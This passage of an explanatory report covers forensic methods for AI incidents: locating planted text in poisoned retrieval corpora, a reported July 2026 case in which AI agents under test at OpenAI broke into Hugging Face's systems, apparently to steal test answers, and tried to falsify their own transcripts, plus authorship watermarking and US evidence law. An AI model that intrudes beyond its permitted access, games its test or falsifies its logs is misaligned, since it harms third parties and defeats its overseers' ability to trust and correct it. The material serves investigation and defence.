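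If several passages support the wrong answer, the system can repeat the search up to three times, with the earlier finds still hidden.

The logged boundaries connect the result to the source. In another version of the payment case, somebody changes the account number in the stored contract chunk. The chunk starts at character 2,400 of the prompt, and the search finds that characters 2,660 to 2,668 are responsible:

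```
position in chunk  = 2660 − 2400    = 260
position in source = 260 + 188160   = 188420
```

The reviewer can then find the original number at characters 188,420 to 188,428 of the extracted contract. If the software added a heading to the chunk, the logged start has to come after the heading.

Cui and Liu tested the system on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO with five kinds of attack and six models. They scored how well the characters it selected matched the planted ones, using F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match. These are the ranges across the five attacks:

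| Method | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| RAGCharacter | 0.86–0.98 | 0.69–0.96 |
| Methods that flag whole chunks | 0.03–0.14 | 0.06–0.34 |

The methods in the second row had little chance of scoring well because they flag whole chunks. If 80 of a chunk's 1,600 characters are false, a method that correctly flags the chunk has a precision of 5% and an F1 of about 0.1. When the researchers adapted three of these methods to select shorter passages, the scores on Natural Questions rose to between 0.31 and 0.82.

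RAGCharacter's own scores also need some caution. The system returns one result for reporting and another that it finds by hiding text. The scores measure the reported result, which the system usually finds by searching for the wrong answer in the chunk. This favours attacks that state the answer word for word, as the researchers acknowledge. The tests also cover only wrong answers that matched a retrieved text. GPT-5-mini declined to answer in at least 88% of cases, so it provided few examples.

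### Screening by token influence

A third method looks for planted text before anyone has reported an error. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measure how strongly each token (a word or part of a word) in a retrieved document affects the model:

```
influence(token i) = ‖ ∇ᵢ log P(y | document) ‖
```

Here y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:" and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the token's embedding. A high value means a tiny change to the embedding would noticeably change the phrase's probability. The system takes the five most influential tokens in each of five documents, leaving out punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It keeps those that recur in several documents. In a second round, it measures which tokens most influence the probability of each remaining word or phrase,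 and raises an alert if the same tokens recur.

At its most sensitive settings, Chen and colleagues' method detected more than 90% of attacks in nearly all combinations of three datasets and six models. When both methods used the same small models, it detected 95% to 100% of attacks, compared with 85% to 99% for RAGForensics. It took one to nine seconds per question, compared with five to 17 for RAGForensics. Chen and colleagues' method also often revealed the answer the attacker wanted.

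With more balanced settings, the method detected 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm for 13% of harmless questions. If one question in 1,000 were under attack, the method would raise about nine true alerts and 1,300 false ones per 10,000 questions. The false alarm rate rose to 39% in a small test where several genuine documents agreed on the answer. The researchers therefore recommend the method only for a first screening.

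The method wouldn't have helped in the payment case, because it needs several documents that support the same answer, and the false account number was in only one item. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which providers of hosted models generally don't offer.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face began its investigation without knowing who was responsible, and much of the evidence was on computers it didn't control.

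Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) presents the reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 9 July at 02:28 UTC to 13 July at 14:14. Hugging Face's accompanying animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613 actions.

Investigators reconstructed the agents' actions mainly from logs that the agents had left on an outside computer they used. According to the summary reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while stopping the intrusion. The investigators linked the entries to individual commands and to answers that the agents had submitted in their test. They then compared the entries with Hugging Face's own logs from its data-processing machines and programming interface. This comparison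 is especially valuable because the agents had tried to falsify their own transcripts, and an entry that also appears in Hugging Face's logs is much harder to dismiss.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how AI agents did much of the analysis. They went through more than 17,000 logged events, built a timeline, listed the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

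The investigators first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The model helped them decipher most of the content that the agents had split up and encrypted. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns other companies not to assume that their investigation tools will work on real attack material.

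The investigators also needed to know what each command had done. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed. Its employee Adrien Carreira added that the agent had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. A list of commands without their outcomes would have made the damage look much worse.

Hugging Face had only part of the outside logs and couldn't decipher everything in them, so 17,613 is a minimum. It inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. On 16 July, it still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

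OpenAI had the missing information. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that after its own investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI's technical report describes related activity from as early as May, two months before the first action that Hugging Face recovered. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour from 26 June.

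The length of the attack depended on which logs people meant. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face later corrected its wording. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July and lost access on 13 July.

### When the logs are missing

Sometimes only the final text survives, for example because someone copied several agents' work into a report and the system later deleted its logs. Nian and colleagues describe a method called implicit execution tracing that can recover part of the history from the text. While each agent writes, software slightly shifts its choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can look for the resulting patterns and estimate which agent wrote which part.

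In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The recovered order of the agents' contributions scored 0.91 to 0.95 on a similarity measure. In a harder test without any information that identified the agents, the method's score fell to between 21% and 24%, while other methods scored at most 4%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the method may be of little use in that setting, unless the score measures something stricter than a single correct guess.

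The method recovers who wrote the text, but not which data the agents read or whether they followed the rules. It can't repair an altered log, and the company has to install it before the incident. It would probably fail on a payment order, because an account number and an amount leave almost no choice of words.

### Using the record in court

If the supplier or an insurer sues, the company has to persuade a court that its evidence is genuine. Rules differ between countries, but courts commonly ask about the chain of custody, which is the history of who held the evidence, when, and what they did with it. For the payment log, this history starts with the reviewer's first copy and its digest, with a new entry each time someone else receives the copy. In the United States, a gap in the chain usually makes the evidence less persuasive but doesn't necessarily exclude it.

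US federal courts also require authentication. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party must offer enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party says it is. For the output of a computer system, the party can describe the system and show that it produces accurate results. The company could explain how the gateway records payments and show that the gateway's log matches the bank's.

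Since December 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person can often replace a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, which experts usually verify by comparing digests. The company must give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. The certificate shows only that the record is authentic, so a qualified person could certify a copy of version 17 of the supplier row even though its account number is wrong.

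Hearsay rules restrict the use of out-of-court statements to prove that their contents are true. They apply to statements by people, so US courts have generally not applied them to entries a machine makes by itself. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker wasn't hearsay because Google Earth had generated it automatically, but said that a marker placed and labelled by a person would be hearsay. By the same reasoning, the gateway's entry for the payment probably isn't hearsay, but a letter from the supplier is. The letter's contents are still hearsay after a model has summarised them. An exception for routine business records may cover some of this material.

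The replays are different because the reviewer ran them for the dispute. An expert would normally present them under Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The expert would have to explain the number of runs, the variation between them and any change of model.

A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The federal judiciary published the draft for comment in August 2025, and under its usual timetable, the rule couldn't take effect before December 2027. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments and targets output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. It would probably cover a language model's conclusion that a particular document caused the payment, but not a plain log entry with an account number. If the rule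 applied, the party would need evidence that the method works on business documents, but the published accuracy figures for RAGForensics come from question-answering datasets.
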